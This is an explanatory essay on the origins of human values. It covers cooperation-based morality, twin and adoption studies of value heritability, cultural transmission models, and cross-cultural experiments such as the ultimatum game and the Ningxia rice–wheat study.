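Curry and colleagues look only at morality, and they try to derive its rules instead of collecting them. In their theory, morality as cooperation, moral rules such as reciprocity are solutions to recurring problems that arise when people could gain by working together.

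Two neighbours can help each other with the harvest. If both help, each gains 3 a year, and if neither helps, each gains 1. A neighbour who accepts help and gives none gains 5. In a single year it pays to cheat. But suppose that each helps for as long as the other does, and stops for good after being cheated. If δ is the chance that there will be another year, helping is at least as good as cheating when

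3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

The left side is the total a neighbour can expect from helping every year. The right side is one year's profit from cheating, followed by 1 in each later year. The condition simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Neighbours who will probably meet again therefore have more reason to return favours than travellers passing through.

The other rules come from other games. Helping relatives can spread the genes that relatives share. Group loyalty suits situations where everyone gains by doing the same thing. Bravery and respect let rivals settle a contest without a fight, because one displays strength and the other gives way. When two equally strong parties bargain over something they can divide, the solution is equal shares, which people call fairness. A rule that the first possessor keeps a thing prevents disputes over property.

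To test whether people everywhere approve of these behaviours, the researchers used a large archive of ethnographies. They chose 60 societies, each covered by at least 1,200 pages in the archive and studied by an anthropologist who had stayed for more than a year and knew the language. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about morality, and two of the researchers judged whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then judged the 1,426 paragraphs they considered relevant. The three resolved all their disagreements through discussion.

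| Behaviour | Paragraphs calling it good | Paragraphs calling it bad | Societies, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 214 | 0 | 47 |
| Helping the group | 127 | 0 | 44 |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 0 | 43 |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 32 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 9 |
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 54 |

Of the 962 observations, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who in one account admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid. Seven other paragraphs showed that the Chuuk respected property.

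The low figure for fairness says more about the coding than about the societies. Before the discussion, the readers' agreement on fairness was poor by a measure called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The researchers found fairness in 59 of the 1,426 paragraphs, and the third reader found it in 170. The third reader had counted any praise of sharing, while the researchers looked for cases in which sharing settled or prevented a dispute. They gave the same answer for 87% of the paragraphs, but because both usually said "no", they would agree on about 85% by chance. κ is therefore only 0.14 for fairness, compared with 0.75 for property. The researchers also found more of the seven rules in societies with more paragraphs, so a missing entry need not mean that a society lacked the rule. No reader called a paragraph positive that another called negative,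 so the main result holds despite these problems.

The breadth of the categories is a more serious weakness. "Helping the group" includes adopting local conventions, and it would be strange for a society to disapprove of following its own. "Reciprocating" includes both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologises, so two societies could handle the same offence in opposite ways and both count as support. The coding also recorded only whether a society held a value, not how strongly. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse, but they could not measure this. Their seven rules therefore describe what societies share, but much of the difference between societies may lie in how they rank those rules.

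Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies by using a computer to look for words connected with each of the seven rules. They again found most of the rules in most societies and in every region, with small differences by region and by how societies get food. The larger sample makes an overlooked counterexample less likely. However, both studies used the same archive, and Alfano and colleagues checked their method against the first study's hand coding. *Gods are watching and so what?* (2023) cautions that studies of this type often have systematically missing data and unrepresentative samples of cultures.

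When the 60-society study appeared, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that its theory didn't explain how individuals come to make moral judgements, or which parts of that ability are innate and which are learned. He argued that rats and dogs cooperate too, presumably without any idea of right and wrong, so the benefits of cooperation cannot explain why people see it as a duty rather than just something pleasant, like ice cream. He also thought that morality covers much more than cooperation, including sex and the treatment of the dead. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (2021) likewise finds that the theory neglects disgust and purity.

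Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban gave an example of a moral rule that hinders cooperation: many people oppose the sale of kidneys even when buyer and seller would both gain. They also described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The player who did more work thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split fairer. Both valued fairness, so that category cannot explain their disagreement, but self-interest can.

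In their reply, Curry and colleagues argued that people moralise disgust only when it helps with a problem of cooperation. For instance, carelessly disposing of a corpse can infect the neighbours. This may be true, but with enough ingenuity one can find a cooperative benefit in almost any rule. They admit that the theory does not yet explain hospitality, the duty that the woman with the honey cake feels strongly.

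Bloom's point about mechanism matters most for a list of generators. The harvest calculation holds for genes that compete over thousands of generations, for two farmers who reason it through, and for a village that copies its neighbour's customs. Curry and colleagues accept this, since they describe morality as a "collection of instincts, intuitions, inventions, and institutions". But they also predict that, if some of the mechanisms are innate, each of the seven types should have its own genetic influences and brain structures. Evidence for this would be a reason to count the types as causes, and they wrote that tests were under way.

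### Values defined by their origin

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* starts from a scenario in which AIs already want to learn human values and ask their makers what "human values" means. The essay considers Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, too loose a starting point for research. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The essay instead defines human values as humans' evolved adaptations about which outcomes they prefer. These include a liking for flowers, seashores, temperatures around 75°F, honesty and freedom within limits. Some values serve a person's own family, such as wanting all the money in every bank, while accepting that most of that money belongs to others is one of the compromises that make society possible.

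Unlike a questionnaire, this definition refers to a cause, but applying it requires knowing which preferences are adaptations and which are more like sloping roofs. The essay concedes that much of evolutionary psychology consists of plausible hypotheses that are hard to test. It also uses "values" more narrowly than the first section did. The woman's inherited liking for sweetness would count, while her attachment to her grandmother's recipe would count only as a product of adaptations that everyone has.

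Restricting values to what most people share has another consequence. Shared intuitions produce only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. Nearly everyone thinks that human extinction would be worse than any tolerable form of society. People disagree about how much freedom to give up for the sake of cohesion, and here the definition is deliberately silent. A utility function, which gives every outcome a number, is compatible with the ordering if it respects all the rankings that do exist:

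if a is better than b, then u(a) > u(b)

There are 24 ways to rank extinction and three forms of society from best to worst. If people agree that extinction is worst, six rankings remain. With ten forms of society, more than 3.6 million remain. An AI that has to choose between those societies needs some further reason, such as their circumstances or what their members have come to want.

Some of the variation may follow an inherited rule. The essay's author suggests in the comments that people who grow up in a society under threat may give more weight to cohesion for the rest of their lives. If this tendency were an adaptation, the definition would include the whole conditional rule. Such a rule would be a true generator, because people would inherit it and it would produce different values from different childhoods.

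Evolved preferences can also harm the people who have them. A taste for sugar and fat was useful when both were scarce but now contributes to diabetes. For such cases, the author resorts to something close to Yudkowsky's proposal, in which AIs would discuss with people what they would want if they knew more. One reader concluded that the essay gives that proposal a starting point but does not replace it.

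Another reader objected that evolved intuitions favour "my tribe", and that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. Research on morality supports this. Curry and colleagues' codebook counts favouring one's own group as a form of cooperation, and they found no society in their ethnographies that condemns helping the group. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) found in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* that adults tended to judge a wrong less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if an authority approved of it.

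The author agrees that people on the African savannah would have favoured their tribe, but thinks that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear-armed alliances, it is wise to count all humans and their pets as one tribe. The essay also treats the ability to reflect on one's values and revise them as an adaptation. But people on the savannah could presumably do this too. Since then, culture has changed how many strangers people depend on and what weapons they have.

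## What do twin and family studies show about genes and upbringing?

Schwartz's questionnaires show that people in many countries organise their values in the same way, but individuals rank those values differently. Researchers study twins, adoptees and their parents to estimate how much of this variation is associated with genes and how much with upbringing.

In 2022 Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued that twin and family studies contradict shard theory, Pope and Turner's account of how people learn their values from a few inherited reward circuits. He called the theory close to a blank slate even though it includes innate rewards, such as babies' liking for sugar, because even the strictest behaviourists accepted a few of those. He asked what role the theory gives genes in everything else, and he thought it traced nearly all the differences between people to family, culture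 and the media.

He countered with a meta-analysis of nearly all published twin studies, which covered 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 49%. Political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable too. He also argued that if genes only set up some reward circuits before birth and experience did the rest, heritability should fall as people age. For intelligence it rises, from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, according to one review. Some heritable tendencies, such as how people vote, invest or raise their children, cannot appear until later in life.

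Pope was surprised that anyone read shard theory this way. He had not studied behaviour genetics closely, but he roughly expected genes to explain about half the variance in a given trait, including values. Shard theory aims to explain how genes influence values, and it does not require everyone to have the same reward circuits. Pope argued that breeders could not have domesticated foxes unless foxes differed genetically in what they found rewarding. The influence of genes can also grow after birth. Similarly, a new reinforcement learning agent acts at random, so its reward function has no effect on its behaviour at first but a large effect after training.

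Byrnes illustrated how this might work with a hypothetical person, Alice, whose reward function would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her. She has a sheltered childhood and never hears any, so she is not an authoritarian child. As an adult she reads more, moves around and meets more people, so she is likely to come across these ideas and find them appealing. An identical twin would probably do the same. Heritability would then rise with age because people need time to discover what suits them. Byrnes added that the reward function itself changes as people mature, most obviously at puberty.

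These replies work because heritability does not show how genes have their effect. One commenter pointed out that playing basketball is probably heritable, perhaps mostly because genes affect height. Similarly, genes that make a child more curious or more easily frightened could affect her politics thirty years later. But if shard theory is compatible with almost any heritability, no heritability figure can support it. Byrnes also admitted that he did not know what kind of reward function would make someone sympathetic to authoritarianism, something a theory of the mechanism would eventually have to explain.

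### Separating genes from upbringing

Identical (monozygotic, MZ) twins have practically the same DNA. Fraternal (dizygotic, DZ) twins share, on average, half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so researchers can compare how similar they are. The standard model divides the variance in a trait into three shares that add up to 1. A is the share that goes with genes, C is the share that goes with the shared environment, and E is everything else. If both kinds of twins share their environment to the same degree, their correlations should be

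rMZ = A + C

rDZ = ½A + C

Solving these equations gives

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = 2rDZ − rMZ

E = 1 − rMZ

Suppose researchers ask twins how important it is to feed a guest well, and the answers correlate at 0.45 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. Genes then account for 40% of the variance (A = 2(0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40), the shared environment for 5% (C = 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05), and everything else for 55% (E = 1 − 0.45 = 0.55).

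"Environment" has a wider meaning here than usual. The University of Gothenburg's guide to the method includes drug use during pregnancy, birth complications, parenting and media consumption. C covers only influences that make twins more *alike*. If a grandmother taught one twin sister to bake and ignored the other, her influence would count towards E, even though it came from within the family, because it made the sisters different. A small C therefore does not show that families have little effect on children.

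### Causes that affect everyone equally

Now suppose a religious revival makes everyone in the country care more about feeding guests, and every answer rises by one point. The correlation between twins depends only on how far each person is from the average:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the answers of the two twins in pair i, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A woman who used to answer 4 when the average was 3.5 now answers 5 when the average is 4.5, so she is still half a point above average. Everyone else's distance from the average is also unchanged, so the correlations remain 0.45 and 0.25, and the estimates remain 40%, 5% and 55%. The twin method therefore attributes none of the variance to the revival, even though the revival changed the values of the entire country.

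This matters for Miller's argument because he described the shared family environment as including everything that children experience by growing up in the same household and culture. A commenter correctly replied that researchers nearly always study twins within one culture, so they can't detect effects that the culture has on everyone. A shared environment of 5% means that differences between families in that country explain little of the variation between its people. It doesn't measure how much their culture affects what they value.

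### Estimates for values

Twito and Knafo-Noam reviewed all the published twin studies of human values in *Beyond culture and the family* (2020). In most studies, and for most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. The lower end of this range somewhat overstates the influence of genes, because it leaves out estimates that the studies could not distinguish from zero. The shared environment generally had weaker effects, and the non-shared environment contributed to every value.

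Much of this research combines Schwartz's ten values into four groups, which form two opposing pairs on his circle. Self-transcendence (concern for other people) is opposite self-enhancement (power and achievement), and openness to change (independence and excitement) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition).

Knafo and Spinath's *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values* (2011) was the first such study of children, and it used a questionnaire. For *Values in Middle Childhood* (2015), Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam tested younger children with pictures. Each child sorted 20 cartoons by importance in their own life, with room for only two at the top and two at the bottom. A different experimenter tested each twin in a pair. For *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations* (2016), Kandler,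 Gottschling and Spinath gave questionnaires to twins and their parents.

| Study | Twins | Values | Genes | Shared environment | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knafo and Spinath | 271 German pairs, aged 7–11 | Conservation versus openness to change | 34% | 0% | 66% |
| | | Self-transcendence versus self-enhancement | 49% | 0% | 51% |
| Uzefovsky and colleagues | 174 Israeli pairs, aged 7 | Self-enhancement | 47% | 0% | 53% |
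| | | Conservation | 31% | 0% | 69% |
| | | Self-transcendence | 29% | 0% | 71% |
| | | Openness to change | 0% | 19% | 81% |
| Kandler and colleagues | 399 German pairs, aged 7–11 | Average of eight values | 26% | 7% | 65% |

In the last row, the missing 2% comes from the parents' influence and from the correlation between that influence and the children's genes. Spinath worked on both German studies, so they may include some of the same families.

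The individual figures in the table are less reliable than the overall pattern. The Israeli study had 62 identical and 112 fraternal pairs. If their correlations were, say, 0.47 and 0.24, A would be 0.46 with a standard error of about 0.27, so the true value could be almost anywhere between zero and one. Researchers narrow this range by dropping C from the model when it appears to be zero, but a modest C can easily look like zero in a small sample. For example, the Israeli study's twin model gave the shared environment no role in how much children valued conservation, even though children from religious families valued it more than other children did. If a family's religiosity correlated at 0.2 with a child's score, it would explain only 0.2² = 4% of the variance, which is too little to detect with 174 pairs.

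Twin studies can detect a large effect of the home when there is one. *Genetic and environmental variation in educational attainment* (2020) pooled 193,518 twins from 16 countries and attributed 43% of the variation in education to genes and 31% to the shared environment. Families evidently make twins more alike in how long they stay at school than in how much they care about achievement or excitement.

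### Changes with age

Religious values are an exception because the home influences them strongly. Uzefovsky and colleagues report that, in a study by Button and colleagues, the heritability of religious values rose from 29% in adolescence to 41% in young adulthood, while the share of variation associated with the shared environment fell only from 44% to 37%. They suggest that children can see their parents' religion, through practices such as saying prayers and keeping holidays, more easily than they can see most other values.

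Genetic influence on political attitudes changes more sharply with age. Hatemi, Funk and colleagues, in *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, combined data on twins followed through childhood and adolescence with data on adults. They found no genetic influence before early adulthood. It appeared in the early twenties, among people who had left their parents' home, and remained fairly stable afterwards. We would expect this if Byrnes is right about Alice, and it is hard to reconcile with a theory in which parents permanently fix their children's politics.

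Openness to change may develop similarly. Uzefovsky and colleagues found no genetic influence on it at age seven, when adults still decide most of what a child does. The German children were up to four years older. But the Israeli sample was so small that chance could explain the difference in results.

Adults' views can change even if they are highly heritable. PsyPost's *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology* describes a study that followed twins for ten years. Genes and environment both contributed to the stability of the twins' political views, while changes came mainly from the environment.

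### Parents and children

Children tend to have values similar to those of their parents, which looks like evidence of socialisation. But parents also give their children half of their genes. Kandler and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by adding 388 mothers and 249 fathers to their twin study. The correlation that genes alone should produce between a parent and a child is

½a²(1 + μ)

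where a² is the genetic share of the variance and μ is the correlation between the parents. For self-transcendence versus self-enhancement, a is 0.69 and μ is 0.20, so the formula predicts ½ × 0.48 × 1.20 ≈ 0.29. The actual correlations, after correction for age and sex, ranged from 0.11 between fathers and daughters to 0.22 between mothers and sons. Parents and children were therefore *less* alike than the genetic estimate predicts, which leaves little for the parents' teaching to explain. One possible reason for the shortfall is that the genes that matter at nine are not all the genes that matter at forty.

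Across the eight values, the direct influence of parents explained about 1% of the variance on average. Another 1% came from a correlation between genes and environment. For example, parents who dislike change may pass on genes for disliking it and also choose a traditional neighbourhood. The environment the twins shared, apart from their parents, explained 7%, and Kandler and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect friends.

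However, the researchers had removed the questions about tradition and universalism to keep the children's questionnaire short. Parents and children usually agree most on tradition, so the study left out the value most likely to show any effect of socialisation. The children were also at an age when they had only begun to describe their own values.

Adoption provides a different test, because adoptive parents are genetically unrelated to their children. If parents and children still have similar values, upbringing is a likely cause. Suppose parents' values correlate at 0.35 with those of their biological children and at 0.15 with those of their adopted children. Upbringing would explain the 0.15, and genes the other 0.20. Because a parent passes on half of their genes, the heritability would be 2 × 0.20 = 40%. The comparison is imperfect because agencies may place children with parents who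 resemble their birth families, and because adoptive homes differ less from one another than homes in general.

Marginal Revolution's *Your political views are not your own* (2021) reports a study of 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over thirty. For most of seven political attitudes, both parents influenced their children through genes and upbringing. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, while the effects of upbringing were largest for political orientation and egalitarianism. The influence of upbringing lasted more than a decade into the children's adulthood.

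This finding limits what we can conclude from the German families. Parents may have little influence on how ambitious or adventurous their children become but still shape their views on taxes. A political position is also easier to pass on than a general priority, because children can hear their parents state it. Some evidence also links upbringing to broader values. Uzefovsky and colleagues cite a study by Kasser and colleagues in which children of restrictive parents valued conformity more, and self-direction less, 26 years later. But restrictive parents may also pass on genes that incline their children to conform.

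In *Heritability* (2025), Byrnes discusses twin and adoption studies as evidence on whether things parents do, such as offering encouragement or getting divorced, systematically change the adult their child becomes. This is a more practical question than whether genes matter more than upbringing, and the answer applies only to the range of homes in the study. If no family in the sample taught its children that strangers are enemies, the study cannot show what such teaching would do.

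### Assumptions that can bias the estimates

The formulas assume that couples pair up at random with respect to the trait. In Kandler and colleagues' sample, couples hardly resembled each other in benevolence but correlated at about 0.25 in hedonism, stimulation and security. When similar people have children together, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genetic differences. Suppose they share 56%, and the true values of A and C are 0.40 and 0.05. The fraternal correlation is then 0.56 × 0.40 + 0.05 ≈ 0.27, instead of the 0.25 expected under random pairing. The formulas give A ≈ 0.35 and C ≈ 0.10, so part of the genetic influence looks like upbringing.

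A second assumption can bias the estimate in the other direction, making A too high. The formulas assume that the environments of identical twins are no more alike than those of fraternal twins. But parents may dress identical twins alike, and the twins may spend more time together. If this extra similarity added 0.05 to the identical-twin correlation in the first example, the correct correlation would be 0.40 instead of 0.45, and A would be 2(0.40 − 0.25) = 0.30 instead of 0.40. The error in A is twice the error in the correlation because the formula doubles the difference between the two correlations. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) used new data to test purely environmental explanations of why twins have similar ideologies, and found little support for them.

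Adding other relatives lets researchers check some of these assumptions. In *Not by Twins Alone*, Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues included parents and non-twin siblings and allowed for measurement error. For most political and social attitudes, the genetic share was even larger than in twin-only studies. However, *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that if culture passes from parent to child in the same proportions as genes do, researchers cannot separate the two without data on families split up by adoption or fostering.

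The formulas sometimes give impossible answers. In Kandler and colleagues' study, benevolence correlated at 0.50 in identical twins and 0.17 in same-sex fraternal twins, which makes C = 0.34 − 0.50 = −0.16, but a share of variance cannot be negative. One explanation is that some genes have effects only in combination. Identical twins share every combination, fraternal twins share few, and parents and children share fewer still. Identical twins may also have more similar experiences than fraternal twins, which would produce the same pattern.

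The remainder, E, is the largest share in most of these studies, but part of it is measurement error. If a child misreads a question, her answer may differ from her twin's for reasons unrelated to their values. The questions about self-direction had a reliability of about 0.63, so roughly 37% of the variance was noise. Dividing the genetic share by the reliability raises it from 39% to 0.39/0.63 ≈ 62%, and the remainder falls from 56% to about 31%. Averaged over all eight values, the correction raises the genetic share from 26% to 37% and lowers the remainder from 65% to 50%. The remainder also includes chance events in brain development, so friends, teachers and experience don't account for all of it.

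Geneticists can avoid the comparison of identical and fraternal twins altogether by measuring DNA. Ordinary siblings share about half of their variable DNA on average, but some pairs share more than others by chance. If a value is 40% heritable, siblings who share 55% should be slightly more alike than siblings who share 45%. The expected difference in their correlations is only

0.40 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.04

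so the method needs enormous samples. Its advantage is that parents do not know which of their children happen to share more DNA, and so cannot treat them more alike for that reason.

Other researchers look for genetic variants associated with a trait. When a commenter asked Miller for genomic studies of values, he listed studies of risk tolerance, impatience, antisocial behaviour, cannabis use and sexual orientation. He agreed that there were not yet good genomic studies of political, religious or moral values. All the percentages for values in this section come from comparing relatives, so they depend on assumptions about how families live.

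### How culture changes heritability

Even a perfect estimate of heritability would apply only to one population at one time. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2020), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, argue that culture keeps changing heritability. For example, fair skin raises the risk of skin cancer in Australia, but the more fair-skinned Australians wear hats and sunscreen, the less the genes for fair skin affect who gets cancer. Similarly, a gene that protects against parasites may be associated with higher intelligence scores where parasites are common, but make no difference to scores where a society has got rid of them. Uchiyama and colleagues call this masking.

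Culture can also raise heritability by making environments more alike. In the simplest case,

h² = V_G / (V_G + V_E)

where h² is heritability, V_G is the variance that goes with genes, and V_E is the variance that goes with everything else. Suppose that V_G is 4 and V_E is 6 for the importance people attach to religion, so heritability is 40%. If every child then attends the same kind of school and V_E falls to 2, heritability rises to 4/6, or 67%, although nobody's genes have changed. If a strict custom later keeps people from developing their own inclinations, V_G might fall to 1, and heritability would fall to 1/3. A heritability of 40% therefore describes the schools and customs of a place as well as the genes of its people.

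Uchiyama and colleagues conclude that behaviour geneticists systematically overestimate the influence of genes. Most samples come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. A study that covers only a narrow range of environments misses much of the variation that culture causes, so the genetic share looks larger than it would in a wider sample. This is a good reason not to apply a German estimate to humanity as a whole, but the estimate can still be correct for Germany, since twin researchers usually claim to describe only the population they sampled.

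Their article drew 29 published commentaries. One, *The evolutionary dance between culture, genes, and everything in between* (2022), agrees that culture and genes affect each other and predicts that better measurement of culture will reveal more of what genes do. Culture could therefore hide genetic influence in one study and exaggerate it in another.

Twin data on education partly test how much heritability varies between societies. The shares of variation in education associated with genes and with the shared environment did not differ between Europe, North America and Australia, and East Asia. But children in all these regions must attend school for many years, so the comparison cannot show what the shares would be in a society where most children never went to school.

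## How do culture and ways of life change what people value?

Twin studies mostly compare people who grew up in the same society, so they cannot detect what that society teaches everyone. To measure that, researchers have to compare societies, but people in different societies usually differ in their genes and surroundings as well as their culture. The most informative studies use accidents of history that changed one of these causes and left the others mostly unchanged.

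### How values pass between people

The rule that a host must feed her guests survives only if each generation learns it. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman built mathematical models of this process, distinguishing between what people learn from parents, other adults and peers. Who people learn from affects how fast values can change. A custom that passes only from parent to child can spread only as fast as the families that practise it grow. But a teacher can pass a new idea to thirty children in a year, and friends can pass it around a school in a week.

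People also choose whom to copy. In an experiment by Maciej Chudek and colleagues (2012), children aged three and four saw two adults while bystanders watched one of them for ten seconds and ignored the other. The odds that a child then copied the watched adult were more than twice the odds of copying the ignored one. If the bystanders had watched her express tastes in food, the children tended to copy her tastes but not her way of using objects. Small children can't easily judge who is successful, so copying whoever gets attention is a reasonable substitute. It can also spread useless habits, as when people copy what a champion eats for breakfast.

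Children follow majorities too. Daniel Haun and colleagues (2012) had two-year-olds watch other children drop balls into a box with three holes. Three children each dropped one ball into the same hole, and a fourth dropped three balls into another. When the two-year-olds were given the box, they tended to choose the hole that more children had used, even though both holes had received the same number of balls. Chimpanzees did the same.

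Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson worked out what such a bias does to a whole community. Let p be the share of people who follow a custom, and p′ the share after everyone has had a chance to copy others. If each person copies somebody at random, p stays the same on average. If people favour the majority, a simple model gives

p′ = p + D · p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where D, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the bias. Suppose that 60% of people in one village feed every guest, and only 40% do in the next. With D = 0.5, the first village moves to 62.4% after one round of copying and the second to 37.6%. After ten rounds, they are at about 97% and 3%. The villagers may have had the same drives, soil and weather all along. A small early difference, perhaps due to chance, was enough to give them opposite customs.

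An inherited tendency to copy the majority would be a generator, as part of the learning rule L, but it would not determine which custom people end up with. It is unclear how much of the tendency is inherited. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that children learn many of their rules for choosing whom to copy from other people, much as they learn to read, which would make those rules part of culture. The chimpanzee result suggests that at least some bias toward majorities is older than human culture.

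Learning a norm takmore than copying, because people also learn what to expect of others. Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues (2008) taught young children a game with an invented name and then had a puppet play it differently. Three-year-olds often protested and told the puppet that the game didn't go like that. Marco Schmidt and colleagues (2016) found that three-year-olds would protest even when they had seen an adult do something only once, with no sign that it was a rule. Children seem ready to treat what other people do as a rule before anyone tells them to. This helps explain how people come to enforce norms, which Byrnes's account of approval left open.

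### Millidge's hypothesis: values as learned concepts

A child can insist on a rule without caring about what it protects. Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, has proposed how a brain might come to care. He hypothesizes that most human values are concepts that people learn from the language of their culture, and that these concepts are only loosely tied to innate drives.

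As a child, the woman with the honey cake hears adults talk about hospitality. Her cortex is learning to predict what people will say and do. Adults often praise or blame one another for how they treat visitors, so the concept "hospitable" helps it make these predictions. At this stage she understands hospitality without necessarily caring about it. But she keeps hearing it together with words like "good" and "right", which she already finds pleasant, and her mother praises her for offering a visitor a chair. The part of her brain that estimates rewards therefore begins to give the concept a positive value. Later she plans her Saturday by asking what a good host would do, and with practice this becomes a habit.

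In Pope and Turner's shard theory, a reward first strengthens a habit, and the habit then grows into a value. Millidge instead thinks that for most values, prediction supplies the concept first and reward attaches to it afterwards.

He also thinks that value can spread from one concept to another. Suppose that the brain stores concepts as points in a space, with related concepts close together, and that the value it gives to a concept is a linear function of its position. If people keep mentioning Y together with X, Y moves some fraction s of the way towards X, and its new value is

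value(Y′) = (1 − s) · value(Y) + s · value(X)

If the woman values hospitality at 10 and the village brass band at 0, and every speech about hospitality also praises the band, the value she places on the band might move 30% of the way toward 10. The band would then be worth 3 to her, although she has never enjoyed its music. Millidge uses this mechanism to explain why propaganda works through repetition, and why people who agree about one political question tend to agree about other, logically unrelated ones.

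Innate drives guide people less when their basic needs are met. A hungry person has a strong reason to look for food, but the drives give a well-fed person in a warm house little guidance about how to spend the evening. Millidge suggests that people then fall back on what they think they should do, which they learn from their culture. If so, social roles would be powerful in comfortable times and start to collapse when following them threatens basic needs.

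Millidge calls much of this speculative and expects many of the details to be wrong, but other research supports some parts well. Neuroscientists have plenty of evidence that dopamine carries signals about unexpected rewards. Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues (2010) combined many experiments in which people repeatedly saw one thing alongside something they liked or disliked, and found that their liking for the first thing shifted by about half a standard deviation on average. It is much less certain that the prefrontal cortex directs the rest of the cortex roughly as a program might prompt a language model, or that the cortex can create rewards for its own abstract concepts.

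The claim that most values are linguistic is also speculative, and it fits some values better than others. Rats look after their pups without words, and a mother can love her baby without thinking about the concept of motherhood. The claim fits hospitality, honour and equality better, since nobody could learn exactly what they require without hearing people talk about them. Studying deaf people who reached adulthood without learning any language would test the claim. If Millidge is right, they should share fewer of their neighbours' values than other deaf people do, even if they have had a similar amount of affection and company.

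### What each comparison holds constant

If values are only loosely tied to drives, people with similar genes and living conditions could still care about very different things. To check this, we need to distinguish causes that usually occur together. Present material conditions include income, climate and the crops people grow. Inherited culture is the rules and ideas that earlier people left behind. Through socialisation, each person adopts some of them. The woman may feed her guests because her larder is full, because the village has an old rule about it, and because her mother taught her to care about the rule. A famine would empty her larder without immediately changing the rule or how much she cares about it.

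| Comparison | Genes | Present conditions | Culture in childhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen small-scale societies | Differ | Differ | Differs |
| A rice farm and a wheat farm in Ningxia, China | Similar | Similar except for the crop | Similar among the first settlers |
| East and West Germans after 1990 | Similar | Same laws, but the East is poorer | Differs |
| Immigrants' children in one country | Differ | Similar | Differs at home |

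### Offers to strangers in 15 societies

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports the results of the ultimatum game, an experiment that 12 field researchers ran in small-scale societies on five continents. One player receives a sum worth a day or two's wages and offers part of it to another. If the other player accepts, both keep their shares, and if not, neither gets anything. If both players cared only about money, the second would accept any amount, so the first would offer as little as possible.

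Nobody found a society that played this way, but average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamelara of Indonesia. In industrial societies they are typically close to 44%. The Machiguenga produce most of what they need within the family. The Lamelara hunt whales in large canoes with crews of a dozen or more, so they need rules for dividing what they catch.

Fear of rejection explains only some offers. The Aché of Paraguay rejected none of 51 offers, yet 94% of Aché proposers offered more than 40%. Aché hunters often leave their kill at the edge of the camp and say they caught nothing. Others then find the meat and share it out carefully. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes rejected offers of more than half. In their societies, a large gift obligates the receiver to the giver, so an unexpectedly generous offer can be alarming.

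Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by how much people gain from working together outside the family and how much they rely on markets. These two measures of a society's way of life accounted for 68% of the variance in average offers between groups. With 15 groups, two irrelevant measures would account for about 2/14, or 14%, by chance. Among individual players, sex, age and relative wealth did not predict offers.

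The researchers suspect that people asked themselves which familiar situation the game resembled. When the Orma of Kenya played a related game, in which players contribute to a common pool, they quickly named it after the *harambee*, a village collection for schools and roads, and gave 58% of their money. The games may therefore measure how people interpret an odd situation as well as what they care about. One of the experimenters adds in an essay for Evonomics that the games involve cash and strangers, not generosity to family or loyalty to friends. A person who offers a stranger little may be putting family and friends first.

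These results also cannot isolate the effect of culture. The Lamelara and the Machiguenga differ in ancestry, climate and diet as well as in customs, and a way of life that requires cooperation may attract cooperative people.

### Rice and wheat

Traditional rice farming takes about twice as much labour as wheat, and neighbours have to share water, so one theory holds that growing rice makes people depend more on one another. Talhelm and Dong (2024) tested this theory in *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, using two state farms that the Chinese government founded 56 kilometres apart in Ningxia in the 1950s. The temperature and rainfall are almost the same on both, but one farm grew rice and the other grew wheat because most of its land lies 50 to 100 metres above the Yellow River, too high for economical irrigation. The government sent people to both farms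 with little regard for their skills or wishes.

Researchers tested 234 farmers. Nearly three-quarters had grown up on the farms, and only one of the 234 was born in a province that mostly grows rice. In one task, the farmers drew circles for themselves and their relatives, and people on the rice farm enlarged their own circle less than the other farmers did. In another, they imagined a business deal in which a friend or a stranger turned out to be honest or dishonest, and they could pay to reward or punish that person. The rice farmers favoured the friend more strongly, by about $24, compared with a $50 difference between students in the United States and Singapore on the same task. Most of the extra favouritism came from harsher punishment of dishonest strangers, so collectivism in this sense does not mean being kinder to everyone.

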